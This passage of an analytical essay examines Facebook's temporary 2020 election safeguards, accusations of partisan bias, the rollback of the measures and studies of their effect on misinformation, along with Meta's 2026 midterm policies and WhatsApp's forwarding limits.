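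Twitter could therefore have ignored politics and still suspended far more Trump supporters. The study doesn't show that Twitter did ignore politics, and the researchers say they can't rule out some bias. People who post election hashtags also aren't representative of voters, and the comparison doesn't establish why Twitter suspended any particular account. The nine months included the attack on the Capitol, when Twitter's staff removed a wave of violent tweets, so part of the gap may reflect suspensions for incitement rather than for sharing false news.

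Another objection is about who decides what counts as misinformation. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected this question from its readers when it covered the study. Conservatives helped produce the lay ratings, which answers much of the objection. But laypeople may distrust a site only because they have never heard of it, and a poor site sometimes publishes a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of site ratings. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to posts, and a note appears only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The study found that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats received notes calling them misleading, though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. A biased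 company or a panel of liberal fact-checkers can't explain that result, although users still choose which posts to write notes about.

Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), a separate team, found in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* that conservatives on Twitter were more likely to see and to share misinformation about Covid-19. They classified users by the sources they shared, so their study has the same weakness as the site ratings.

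A conservative could accept all these numbers and still object to the rule, because the platform chose which fault to penalize and could have chosen one more common on the left. US discrimination law similarly distinguishes between treating people unequally and applying one rule that affects them unequally. The research mostly rebuts the charge of unequal treatment. Whether the unequal effects are unfair depends on how much harm the penalized posts do, and link counts don't measure that harm.

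The unequal effect was unavoidable in November 2020 because only one of the two main candidates was claiming that the election had been stolen. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, the House investigators' leaked draft, reports that as much as 70 percent of the material from Facebook pages that attacked the election's legitimacy came from publishers with low NEQ scores. An NEQ demotion that worked better against those claims would also have further reduced the reach of publishers on Trump's side.

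### "Correct the record" and "hate bait"

Some people who worked on safeguards at Facebook say executives rejected features because of such effects. Roose and colleagues describe two cases from before the 2020 election.

"Correct the record" would have notified people who had interacted with false news and directed them to an independent fact-check. Facebook already sent such notices to people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend them to other subjects. Two people familiar with the discussions said policy executives vetoed the extension. The executives feared it would disproportionately notify people who had shared false stories from right-wing websites.

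Facebook used a classifier called "hate bait" to demote posts in groups that broke no hate-speech rule but provoked many hateful comments. Two people said the policy team stopped it from being used on pages, which publishers and public figures run, after concluding that it would mainly affect right-wing publishers there.

Rosen denied that political concerns or lost usage had stopped either project. He said that "correct the record" had been less effective than the company hoped, and that using the hate-bait classifier on pages could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments. Opponents could also flood a page with abuse to reduce its reach.

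Rosen's point about pages has some merit. Facebook had a reason to treat pages and groups differently because almost anyone can comment on a public page, while a group can control who joins. His explanation for "correct the record" is harder to assess because the *Times* reports no test results, the employees spoke anonymously, and Rosen had a reputation to protect. The feature may also have been mediocre, with executives unwilling to improve it because of its political effects.

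Facebook's procedures gave political objections a good chance of prevailing. The House draft says that public policy staff reviewed product changes for "defensibility" and "legitimacy," which the investigators link to political and public-relations risk. Those staff had final approval over the civic integrity team's work. The draft also describes senior leaders stepping in to stop Facebook from demoting right-wing publishers that had too many strikes from fact-checkers.

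But fear of backlash didn't always stop Facebook from acting. In June 2020, an internal intelligence report warned that action against QAnon, a conspiracy theory popular among Trump's supporters, could bring charges of anti-conservative bias because the president and other politicians had shared its ideas. In August, Facebook still removed thousands of groups, pages and accounts linked to QAnon and to militias.

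### What the investigators concluded about motive

The former House investigators write in Just Security that they found "little direct evidence" that platforms avoided action in the 2020 election to protect their profits, though they had thought they might find it. Employees who pushed for bold action, including the break-glass measures, were more likely to meet political resistance than explicitly financial resistance. The draft puts this more strongly for Facebook, attributing the company's failure to control Stop the Steal more to fear of angering Republicans than to the pursuit of engagement.

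Much of their evidence concerns Facebook's lack of a rule against election delegitimization, the broad message that the result was illegitimate. The company had rules about specific false claims of voter fraud, but it treated delegitimization as political opinion. Moderators worried about a Stop the Steal group could not act until it had broken enough other rules. Facebook took action against 43 of the 321 such groups that appeared by the end of November.

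Brian Fishman, who headed Facebook's policy on dangerous organizations, told the committee he thought a ban on election delegitimization would have been indefensible. So much of the right's media was taking part in election denial, he said, that Facebook would have had to silence a large share of conservative publishers, politicians and commentators. He described Stop the Steal as a "genuine, misinformed view."

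Fishman nevertheless thought Facebook should have acted more forcefully against Stop the Steal. The movement's groups contained far more calls for violence than other political groups, and their membership overlapped with militia pages that Facebook had already removed. The company could have designated it a "violence-inducing conspiracy network," the category it had used for QAnon. He also suggested a policy against coordinated social harm, though the draft dates that policy to 2021, which would have been too late.

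Facebook had no general ban on election denial, which the investigators treat as part of a pattern of tolerating bad behavior to avoid angering the right. Fishman's testimony allows a more generous reading. A company might refuse to suppress a belief held by much of one party because doing so would be wrong in a democracy, even if no politician could retaliate. That reasoning would explain the lack of a ban, but it doesn't excuse inaction against organizers whose groups were calling for violence.

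Facebook also declined to study the problem. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the civic integrity team, proposed a working group on election delegitimization after the vote. By his account, Rosen replied that even studying it would "create momentum and expectation for action" that Rosen did not support. Chakrabarti wrote this in a complaint about Rosen's leadership, after a performance review in which Rosen told him to have "zero drama" with other teams. He was not a neutral witness, but Fishman also did not recall any such study before January 6.

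The investigators are critics of the platforms. In their essay, they call for the public to hold social media companies to account and argue that conservatives who complain of bias have it "completely backward." Their finding about money still deserves some weight because it went against their suspicion. But the finding is limited. According to the same draft, Facebook withdrew the cap on group invitations in December 2020 because of the cap's effect on growth. Fear of Republicans can also be partly financial, since a hostile Congress can pass laws that reduce a company's revenue.

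Most of this evidence explains why Facebook did not adopt certain safeguards, rather than why it withdrew others. By December 2020, Trump had lost the election, and Roose and colleagues expected his departure to make cleaning up the platform easier. Some of the pressure that month was to keep safeguards in place. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Facebook to keep its protections through the Georgia runoff elections on January 5. Facebook's leaders believed that the break-glass measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm its ordinary systems, and that a state election did not qualify.

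### January 2025

For years, both parties had pressed Facebook to change its moderation. Republicans accused it of censoring conservatives. In 2021, the Biden White House urged it to do more against posts about Covid-19 vaccines, and House Republicans later concluded that the White House had coerced Facebook, YouTube and Amazon into changing their rules. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over such contacts had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether officials had broken the law. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that August that the pressure had been wrong.

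In January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its US fact-checking program and eased its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. It also stopped scanning proactively for violations it considered less severe. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to too many errors and too much censorship. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld described the changes as a concession to longstanding conservative criticism and said that Zuckerberg was trying to mend his relationship with Trump.

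Meta's stated reason for ending its US fact-checking program, that it made too many mistakes, is hard to separate from the political one, since conservatives were complaining about errors too. Meta reportedly kept its fact-checking partnerships in other countries, though too many mistakes would have been a reason to end the program everywhere. The company may have wanted to try the replacement in one country first, but ending the program only in the United States also fits a response to US politics.

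The government continued to press platforms after Trump took office. On his first day, he signed an executive order against federal involvement in censorship, and a month later the Federal Trade Commission invited the public to report platforms that had restricted them for their views. Meta paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook after the Capitol attack, according to Popular Information's *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*. The same article reports that in October 2025, the Justice Department asked Meta to take down a Facebook page that tracked immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta complied. Officials who object to moderation in general may still want a platform to remove particular posts, so a company can't end political pressure just by moderating less.

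### Safeguards in the 2026 midterms

Meta (2026) published its plan for the November 2026 midterm elections in February and updated it in June. The plan does not mention demotions or changes to feed ranking. That doesn't prove Meta used none, because it also disclosed little about those measures in 2020.

| Safeguard | Status for the 2026 midterms |
|---|---|
| Block on new political ads in the final week | Kept |
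| Election Operations Center, where staff monitor for abuse | Kept |
| Rules against voter interference, electoral violence and false voting information | Kept all year |
| Labels and disclosure rules for AI-generated material | Kept all year, with more information on ads from June |
| US fact-checking by outside organizations | Dropped in January 2025 |
| Community Notes | Replaced fact-checking |
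| Emergency demotions and ranking changes | None announced |

Meta's block on new political ads is a temporary safeguard, set by the calendar for the final week before Election Day. Meta says it blocks new ads because opponents may not have time to contest new claims. Advertisers may keep running an ad that at least one person has already seen. Greenwood (2026), in *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know*, reported on October 26 that the block was about to begin, and Meta announced the next day that it had activated the operations center for the final week.

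The loss of fact-checking matters more for ordinary posts. In the *Meta Election Integrity Letter 8.17.26* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026), 19 House Democrats complain that a Community Note adds information to a post without slowing its spread, whereas Facebook used to demote or remove posts that fact-checkers had flagged. They also cite internal documents showing that Meta could automate up to 90 percent of its reviews of privacy and integrity risks, and they ask Zuckerberg to compare the staff and budget for election work in 2026 with those of 2020 and 2024.

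Other platforms also reduced their protections. Social media companies cut the teams that worked on user safety and misinformation while Republicans were accusing them of censorship, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections*. Google, however, announced stronger measures against misuse of its AI tools before the midterms. Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026), who want platforms to do more about political violence, argued in *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* that the country was entering the campaign with "fewer protections than we've had in a decade."

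Accusations of bias continued after Meta's retreat from moderation, but they now came largely from the left. On October 17, Meta's automated systems took down the Instagram account of No Kings, the anti-Trump movement, for about 90 minutes while its supporters were holding rallies and encouraging people to vote early. TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests* quotes Meta's first explanation, that unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting had set off the systems. The organizers rejected this, saying that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous day. According to The Straits Times' *Meta apologises for ‘No Kings’ Instagram blackout as organisers demand answers*, Meta later said that someone had used a tool based on Claude, an AI model, to read profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and that the systems had mistaken this activity for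 a bot's.

Ten days later, Instagram temporarily suspended a Spanish-language campaign account belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic Senate candidate in Florida. IBTimes UK's *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended* reports that 14 state attorneys general had by then demanded further explanation of the No Kings suspension. Senator Chris Murphy promised to put it on a list of investigations if Democrats won control of Congress, according to *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow* in the progressive outlet Common Dreams.

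These suspensions don't show that Meta favored Trump, because a few prominent accounts are weak evidence of bias against the left, just as they were weak evidence of bias against the right in 2020. But Meta gave outsiders little information to check its explanation. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions independently, complained that the company had still not published measures of how well its election enforcement worked, which the board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election. The board also asked why No Kings was not in cross-check, a program in which a person reviews decisions about important accounts before Meta acts.

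Common Dreams, citing the Associated Press, reports that a Brazilian electoral judge barred Meta from restricting political content in a way that created an imbalance between President Lula and his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta blamed technical glitches for the restrictions on Lula's accounts. Read literally, such an order could also prohibit a neutral safeguard whenever one candidate's supporters broke the rules more often.

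### Whether a time limit reduces the exposure

A temporary safeguard can look much more partisan than a standing one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a demotion affects 600 posts from party A and 400 from party B in an ordinary month. After a disputed election, party A's candidate claims fraud, and for one month the demotion affects 5,400 posts from party A and 600 from party B.

| | Party A posts | Party B posts | Party A's share |
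|---|---|---|---|
| On for the disputed month only | 5,400 | 600 | 90% |
| On all year | 12,000 | 5,000 | 71% |

The time limit reduces demotions for party A by 6,600, but its supporters receive nine in ten of those that remain, just when their candidate is contesting the result. A politician who wants to allege bias will find the temporary version easier to attack, if he knows about it.

Temporary safeguards gave Facebook political protection in 2020, perhaps largely because few users knew that it was demoting posts by classifier score. The House draft describes triumph and relief inside the company after Election Day because it had avoided a repeat of the political backlash of 2016. The relief ended on January 6, when critics on the left attacked the company for having switched measures off. A company can anger people both by starting a temporary safeguard and by ending it.

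Publicly visible actions have given platforms less protection. Facebook's suspension of Trump was also temporary, yet it led to the $25 million settlement. That case involved a named politician who later regained power, so it is weak evidence about demotions spread over millions of users. Facebook kept US fact-checking, a standing safeguard, throughout Trump's first term but dropped it as his second approached, so standing safeguards are also vulnerable to a hostile enough government.

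The ad block has proved more durable. Campaigns & Elections' *Meta Will Continue Banning New Political Ads Before Election Day* reports that Meta has used a version of it in US general elections since 2020 and kept it when it dropped fact-checking, even though by 2026 the company was preparing to spend tens of millions of dollars on politicians friendly to the AI industry. The block applies to every party, and campaigns know months ahead when it will begin. Before the 2022 midterms, Meta (2022) promised to lift the restriction the day after the vote and said it had no plans to extend it. In 2020, by contrast, Facebook stopped all US political ads once the polls closed and did not fully lift that ban until March 2021.

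The ad block seems politically easier to defend because Meta commits to it in advance, more than because it is short. A standing safeguard that a company adopts long before an election has the same advantage, because nobody yet knows whose supporters it will affect most. Facebook's ranking changes of November 2020 did not have this advantage, since Zuckerberg approved extra weight for NEQ scores after Trump had begun calling the election rigged. The ad block is also easier to defend because it restricts little. Campaigns can submit their ads early, and the block doesn't affect ordinary posts or group invitations, through which Stop the Steal spread.

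## What the measures achieved, in and out of a crisis

A safeguard that restricts little is easy to defend but may achieve little. Facebook's blunter measures of 2020 need a stronger defense, and the best one would be evidence that they kept people from seeing false and inciting posts. Most of the evidence compares Facebook before and after a change, because the company gave outsiders too little information to conduct much stronger studies.

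### The share of news from untrustworthy sources

After the 2020 election, untrustworthy outlets made up a smaller share of the news that Facebook users saw. Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to more than a thousand news sources, using data that Meta supplied to researchers. They treated a source as untrustworthy if Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, rated its factual reporting as mixed or worse. Between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021, such sources' share of news views was about 24 percent smaller than in the surrounding months, a relative drop like that from 10 percent of views to 7.6. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

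The timing suggests that the break-glass measures contributed to the fall, but the dates match only loosely. Facebook removed the extra weight for NEQ scores on December 10 and restored its NEQ measures only briefly after the attack on the Capitol. If that weight had caused the whole fall, the share of untrustworthy news should have risen again in late December, but a four-month average can't show whether it did. But false stories about the election may have multiplied after the vote, in which case the 24 percent figure understates what the measures achieved.

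A large experiment on Facebook's feed also ran that fall. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. A control group kept the feed ranked by Facebook's software. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The team had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press, but it made no significant difference over the three months.

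For much of the experiment, the control group did not have Facebook's everyday ranking, because Facebook was adding emergency changes to the ranked feed. The paper did not report these changes. The period in which Bagchi and colleagues found fewer views of untrustworthy news covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. The experiment's result is therefore weaker evidence for the everyday ranking, and against permanent safeguards, than it may seem.

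A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage but did not create it. Suppose they lowered the level of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 percent on 51 of the 91 days and had no effect on the chronological feed. Over the whole experiment, they would then have lowered the ranked feed's average by about 13 percent. If the chronological feed's level is set at 100, the ranked feed averaged about 59 and would have averaged about 68 without the changes. The gap between the feeds would have been 32 percent instead of 41. The 24 percent may not carry over exactly, because Guess and colleagues classified posts by the record of the account behind them, while Bagchi and colleagues classified links by the outlet's rating.

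Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, Jackson reports, and say they had cautioned that the findings were more nuanced, and the questions more complex, than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defense of the experiment as a comparison of two feeds in the autumn of 2020, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the ranked feed performs in an ordinary month, because the paper did not warn that the ranking was unusual. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, by critics of research partnerships with Meta, makes the same complaint about the partnership's original publications, none of which explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures.

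In a companion experiment that came closer to testing a safeguard, researchers removed reshared posts from some users' feeds. This reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*. Such content made up only 2.6 percent of feeds on average, so the change removed less than one untrustworthy post per hundred posts. It also reduced users' knowledge of the news and did not significantly affect polarization.

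This result is stronger causal evidence than any before-and-after comparison. It agrees in direction with Facebook's internal estimate for controls on deep reshares. But the researchers removed all reshares, not just the deep ones, and they also studied an election season.

### How far false posts spread

González-Bailón and colleagues followed individual posts instead of news outlets. They started with about a billion posts that US adults had reshared at least once between July 1, 2020, and February 1, 2021. They traced each post's cascade, meaning the post and all the reshares that followed from it. To protect users' privacy, Meta gave them detailed data only on the 12.1 million cascades with at least 100 reshares. These were 1.2 percent of the total but received more than half of all views. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated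 it false.

The study then used the known dates of the break-glass measures to divide the seven months into periods of low- and high-intensity moderation. The table gives the average number of reshares per large cascade.

| Period | Moderation | False posts | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 to October 8 | Low | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| October 9 to December 10 | High | 495 | 674 | 928 |
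| December 11 to 31 | Low | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January 1 to 31 | High | 534 | 645 | 798 |

Only the spread of false posts followed the intensity of moderation throughout. False cascades shrank by 36 percent in October, when Facebook introduced many of the measures, while large cascades in general shrank by 2 percent. After the December rollback, false cascades grew by 16 percent, while political cascades and cascades in general continued to shrink. A general loss of interest in politics or in Facebook would not easily explain that pattern.

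In December, however, the average for false posts regained only 77 of the 275 reshares it had lost. If the break-glass measures had caused the whole fall and Facebook had withdrawn all of them, the average should have returned to about 770. But Facebook kept a few measures, and the recovery was measured over only three weeks, which included Christmas. The January figure is also less reliable, because posts from late that month had little time to spread before the data ended.

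The average can also understate a safeguard's effect, because it leaves out posts with too few reshares, such as one that stops at 90. Suppose three false posts would have received 120, 300 and 1,500 reshares, and a demotion halves each number. The first post now has only 60 and drops out of the data, while the other two average 450. The average falls by 30 percent, from 640 to 450, even though every post lost half its reshares.

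The number of large cascades is therefore as important as their size, and it changed much more. Between July 1 and December 1, the number of large false cascades fell by about 90 percent, compared with about 70 percent for political posts and 30 percent for all posts. Views of large false cascades fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election. They jumped the day after the vote, fell to very low levels in the second half of November, and rose again as Facebook withdrew its measures. In early to mid-December, the number of large false cascades grew roughly tenfold.

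The decline began in July, well before most of the break-glass measures, which is the main difficulty in crediting them for it. The researchers suspect that Facebook made other important changes that it has not documented. They think the simplest explanation is that Facebook stepped up moderation in general as the election approached and that the break-glass measures sped up the decline. They argue that false posts should have become more common as the vote neared, so something must have held them back. On Twitter, one study found such a surge before the 2016 election, though another found a smaller one in 2020.

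González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that the spike on November 4 may have occurred because the measures were poorly suited to the false posts then circulating, or because enforcement could not keep up with the supply. Whatever the reason, the measures seem to have done worst on the day when Stop the Steal was growing fastest.

All of these are overlaps in timing, and the researchers say their data can't establish causes. Meta's refusal to share more detail about its measures made the timing harder to interpret. The false ratings are also an imperfect guide, because Facebook helped choose which posts fact-checkers saw and demoted the ones they rated false. If fact-checkers worked faster in October than in July, that alone could have made false cascades smaller.

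### Traffic to publishers' websites

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2023), in *Facebook's News Feed Algorithm and the 2020 US Election*, found a much weaker effect. They examined the desktop browsing of 1.3 million Americans to see how the extra weight for NEQ scores had affected publishers' traffic. According to a summary in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025), low-quality publishers received fewer visits a day, but their traffic hardly changed from one month to the next. Referrals from Facebook fell after the election for both high-quality and low-quality sources.

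These findings can be consistent with a 24 percent fall in the share of views, because publishers also get visits from search engines, newsletters and people who go straight to their sites. If a fifth of a publisher's visits come from Facebook and a quarter of those disappear, its total traffic falls by only 5 percent. The NEQ change was also brief, so its effect would look smaller in a monthly total.

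The two studies also counted different things. Bandy and Diakopoulos reported no substantial change in views for five prominent outlets, whereas Bagchi and colleagues looked at average views per news item across more than a thousand sources. People can see a headline about stolen ballots on Facebook without visiting any website, so the NEQ change could have reduced exposure to such headlines with little effect on publishers' traffic.

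Media Matters (2020), a liberal group that monitors conservative media, also doubted that the change had worked. It found that right-leaning pages kept their typical engagement in the 20 days after the election and still earned more interactions than other pages. But right-leaning pages are not the same as low-quality ones, and their followers had unusual reasons to be active while their candidate was disputing the result. The NEQ change may have offset a surge in engagement, or it may have been too weak to have a noticeable effect. Researchers would need data on users who kept the old ranking through those weeks to tell which explanation is right.

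### Four years with less political content

Facebook's emergency measures ran for weeks or months, so they provide little evidence of what a safeguard achieves over years. Meta's reduction of news and political content in the Facebook feed lasted much longer. Meta began testing it in February 2021, had applied it worldwide by July 2022, and announced its end in January 2025. The reduction was a standing safeguard in that it applied in quiet months as well as during elections, though it targeted news and politics in general, not falsehoods specifically.

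Talaga and colleagues collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025, and 7.9 billion user reactions to them. They used reactions as a proxy for visibility, though only some of the users who see a post react. They looked for dates when the pattern of reactions changed, then estimated the average number of reactions to a typical post in each period between those dates.

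| Period | Reactions per news post | Meta's policy |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | Mostly before the reduction |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Testing |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Wider testing, then applied worldwide |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | In force, with further changes in April 2023 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | In force |
| April to December 2024 | 633 | In force |
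| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Ended in January 2025 |

Reactions to the news organizations' posts fell by 78 percent from the first period to the lowest. The organizations had not posted less, and neither Facebook's US user base nor traffic to a sample of the outlets' own websites showed a comparable decline. The researchers also tracked 21 pages unrelated to news, including those of Netflix, Walmart and the National Football League, and reactions to their posts rose by 78 percent over the same period.

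The researchers used those pages to estimate what would have happened to news without Meta's changes. If reactions to other pages multiplied by 1.78 while reactions to news fell to 0.22 of their earlier level, news ended up with 0.22/1.78, or about 12 percent, of the reactions it would otherwise have had. That probably exaggerates the effect, because other posts replace the news that Facebook removes from a feed, so the reduction may itself have increased reactions to the Netflix and football pages.

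The fall also looks larger because it is measured from a period that included the early pandemic and a presidential election, when interest in news was high. News posts averaged about 1,551 reactions in the two years before that period, and the fall from that average to 520 is about two-thirds.

Facebook's reduction affected good journalism as well as bad. Low-quality outlets had attracted the most reactions per post, especially around presidential elections, and they lost the most. But high-quality outlets also lost heavily, and all three quality groups fell to similarly low levels during the reduction. The effect on untrustworthy publishers lasted for years, and even their peak around the 2024 election was markedly lower than in 2016 and 2020. Talaga and colleagues cite research in which exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces false beliefs, so the loss of accurate reporting may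 have offset some of the benefit.

After Meta reversed the policy, reactions rose to about half their level of 2020–21. The increase occurred only among low- and medium-quality outlets. This rise is weaker evidence than the long decline, because the data stop on February 13, 2025, and Donald Trump's return to office was drawing attention to the news at the same time. The best estimate for when the rise began is December 9, 2024, about a month before Meta announced the reversal, although the plausible range extends to January 12.

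A permanent safeguard aimed at particular outlets could become outdated. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that an earlier algorithm change coincided with a sudden drop in engagement with a group of outlets that scored around 0.28 for quality. Later, users gradually engaged more with outlets that scored around 0.38. The pandemic may have created new demand for these outlets, or they may have filled the gap the first group left. In either case, a company that kept such a safeguard would need to keep updating it.

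### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp, the encrypted messaging service that Meta owns, has used a content-neutral limit on forwarding instead. The company introduced it in response to mob lynchings in India that followed rumors about child abductions spread on WhatsApp. For a six-month trial, users in India could forward a message to only five chats at once and users elsewhere to 20, Fortune (2019) reported. WhatsApp extended the limit of five worldwide in January 2019. That limit was still in force in April 2020, when WhatsApp responded to the pandemic by adding a stricter one for messages that had already been forwarded many times. Users could forward these to only one chat at a time, according to DW's *WhatsApp restricts spread of misinformation* (2020).

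WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits reduced forwarding by 25 percent worldwide (IOL, *WhatsApp announces 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after implementing restriction*). It also reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70 percent within about two weeks of the stricter limit (The Next Web, *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits*, 2020).

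Part of the 70 percent drop follows from the rule itself. Someone who always forwarded such messages to five chats and now forwards them to one sends 80 percent fewer, whatever the messages contain. The figure suggests that few people got around the limit by forwarding the same message repeatedly. It counts rumors together with the jokes and prayers that WhatsApp said it was happy for people to share. People probably saw fewer false claims, but the company gave no count of them.

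Before WhatsApp introduced its stricter limit, de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019) tested the limit of five by simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They collected 784,000 distinct images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around national elections, mapped which groups had members in common, and simulated a message spreading through these networks like an infection. Limits on forwarding and broadcasting slowed the spread by a factor of about ten but did not prevent highly viral messages from reaching the whole network.

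A simplified model explains both results. Suppose each person who forwards a message sends it to *k* chats with *n* readers each, and a proportion *a* of those readers forward it in turn. Then each forwarder produces, on average,

*R* = *k* × *n* × *a*

new forwarders. A message spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose each chat has 20 readers. If 3 percent of readers forward a mildly interesting rumor, *R* is 3 with a limit of five chats and 0.6 with a limit of one, so the stricter limit stops it. If 10 percent forward an alarming rumor, *R* is 10 with the first limit and 2 with the second. The alarming rumor still spreads, but it takes about 20 rounds of forwarding to produce a million new forwarders in a single round, instead of six.

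A delay can matter a good deal because most messages are short-lived. About 80 percent of the images lasted no more than two days, so a rumor that spreads more slowly may lose its audience before it reaches most people. But even with a forwarding limit of five, a message that held people's interest for 100 steps of the simulation reached more than half of users. De Freitas Melo and colleagues therefore proposed that WhatsApp add a temporary safeguard to the standing limit by briefly restricting forwarding for suspect users and content, especially during elections.

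The simulation covers only public groups, but most WhatsApp conversations are private. It is therefore better evidence of how a forwarding limit works than of how many false messages WhatsApp's limits stopped.

### Whether the benefit is confined to crises

The benefits are probably largest during crises but not confined to them. Meta's reduction of political content kept reactions to low-quality outlets down for years, and a forwarding limit works the same way whatever the news. The amount of harmful material varies, however. Talaga and colleagues found statistically significant differences between low- and high-quality outlets only around presidential elections, when the low-quality ones drew the most reactions, so a demotion based on quality would have the most to correct at those times. But with only 40 outlets, the study could easily have missed smaller differences in other months.

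A small benefit over many months can add up to more than a large one over a few weeks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard always prevents 40 percent of harmful views and a crisis lasts six weeks.

| | Crisis (1.5 months) | Rest of the year (10.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful views a month without the safeguard | 100 million | 20 million |
| Views prevented a month | 40 million | 8 million |
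| Views prevented in total | 60 million | 84 million |

A company that switched this safeguard off after the crisis would lose more than half of the safeguard's yearly benefit. Even if each harmful view did twice as much damage during the crisis as at other times, the quiet months would still account for about 40 percent of the benefit. That could be enough to justify keeping a safeguard with mild side effects, though it might not be enough if the side effects were serious.

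None of these studies supplies real numbers for such a table, because none measures the same safeguard both during a crisis and outside one. A company could get those numbers by randomizing the rollback. When a crisis seemed to be over, it would divide its users into large clusters, such as cities, and withdraw the safeguard from a random half of the clusters. The other half would keep it for at least a year, preferably through the next election. Each month, independent reviewers would label a sample of posts without knowing which half they came from, and the company would compare how often users in each half saw false or inciting posts. If the difference disappeared in quiet months and returned with the next crisis, the safeguard's benefit would be limited to crises.

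González-Bailón and colleagues find it hard to imagine a system-wide randomized trial of the break-glass measures, partly because Facebook introduced them in response to outside events. This is a strong objection to randomizing when a safeguard starts, since few people would accept leaving half the country unprotected on election night, but a much weaker one to randomizing when it ends, because by then the company has already decided that the protection is no longer necessary.

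The trial needs clusters because false posts on Facebook spread largely from friend to friend. If the company withdrew the safeguard from scattered individuals, they would still benefit from having friends who kept it, and the comparison would understate its effect. Clusters would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people have friends in other cities. A trial would also be unlikely to detect an effect on something as rare as a riot. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that social media can easily violate the assumptions behind randomized trials, especially when researchers study effects on a whole society. It recommends combining experiments with observational evidence, as researchers do in epidemiology and climate science.

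Meta could probably run such a trial. It took about 17 months to extend its reduction of political content from the first test users to everyone, so it can evidently keep different users on different settings for more than a year.

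## Whether a company can tell when a crisis begins and ends

Even with a randomized rollback, someone must decide that the crisis is over. Facebook made that decision in stages from late November 2020. The leaked draft by the January 6th Select Committee's investigators gives dates for a dozen measures and, separately, for the cap on group invitations.

| Measure | Before January 6 | From January 6 |
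|---|---|---|
| Demotion of posts with voter-fraud keywords | Off November 30 | Back January 6 for a new claim; off January 30 |
| Comment freeze in groups with many hateful or violent comments | Off December 1 | Back; off January 29 |
| Proportional demotion | Halved December 2, off December 3 | Back; off January 25 |
| Demotion of users who repeatedly posted false items | Halved December 2, off December 3 | Back January 14; off January 29 |
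| Loss of ranking boosts for posts from groups Facebook wouldn't recommend | Off December 7 | Back; off April 5 |
| Hate-speech demotion | Threshold raised to 70 percent December 9 | Back to 50 percent until January 25; kept in modified form |
| Extra weight for NEQ scores in news ranking | Cut in steps from December 1, off December 10 | Back January 13; off February 16 |
| Ban on suggesting pages with low NEQ scores | Cut in steps from December 1, off December 10 | Back; off February 16 |
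| Virality circuit breaker | Cut in steps from December 1, off December 10 | No return listed |
| Cap on group invitations | Off December 16 | Back; later lifted again |

Facebook withdrew eight of the twelve measures between November 30 and December 10, and brought seven of them back after the attack. It weakened a ninth and never withdrew the other three, which covered low-NEQ videos, new groups and civic groups.

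On December 8, a staff member noted that Facebook had switched off three measures for groups too early because of an "execution error." One was the comment freeze, and another stopped groups from adding claims of a stolen election to their names. The company decided not to turn them back on because the mistake was unlikely to be obvious and fixing it wasn't "worth the risk."

### Whether December was too early

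Rosen says Facebook kept many of the measures on after signals of possible threats had leveled off and more than a month after news organizations called the race. That could be true of the whole list, but four of the eight withdrawn measures were off by December 3, 26 days after the call. Facebook rolled back at least 34 of the 63 measures, so at most 29 stayed on throughout.

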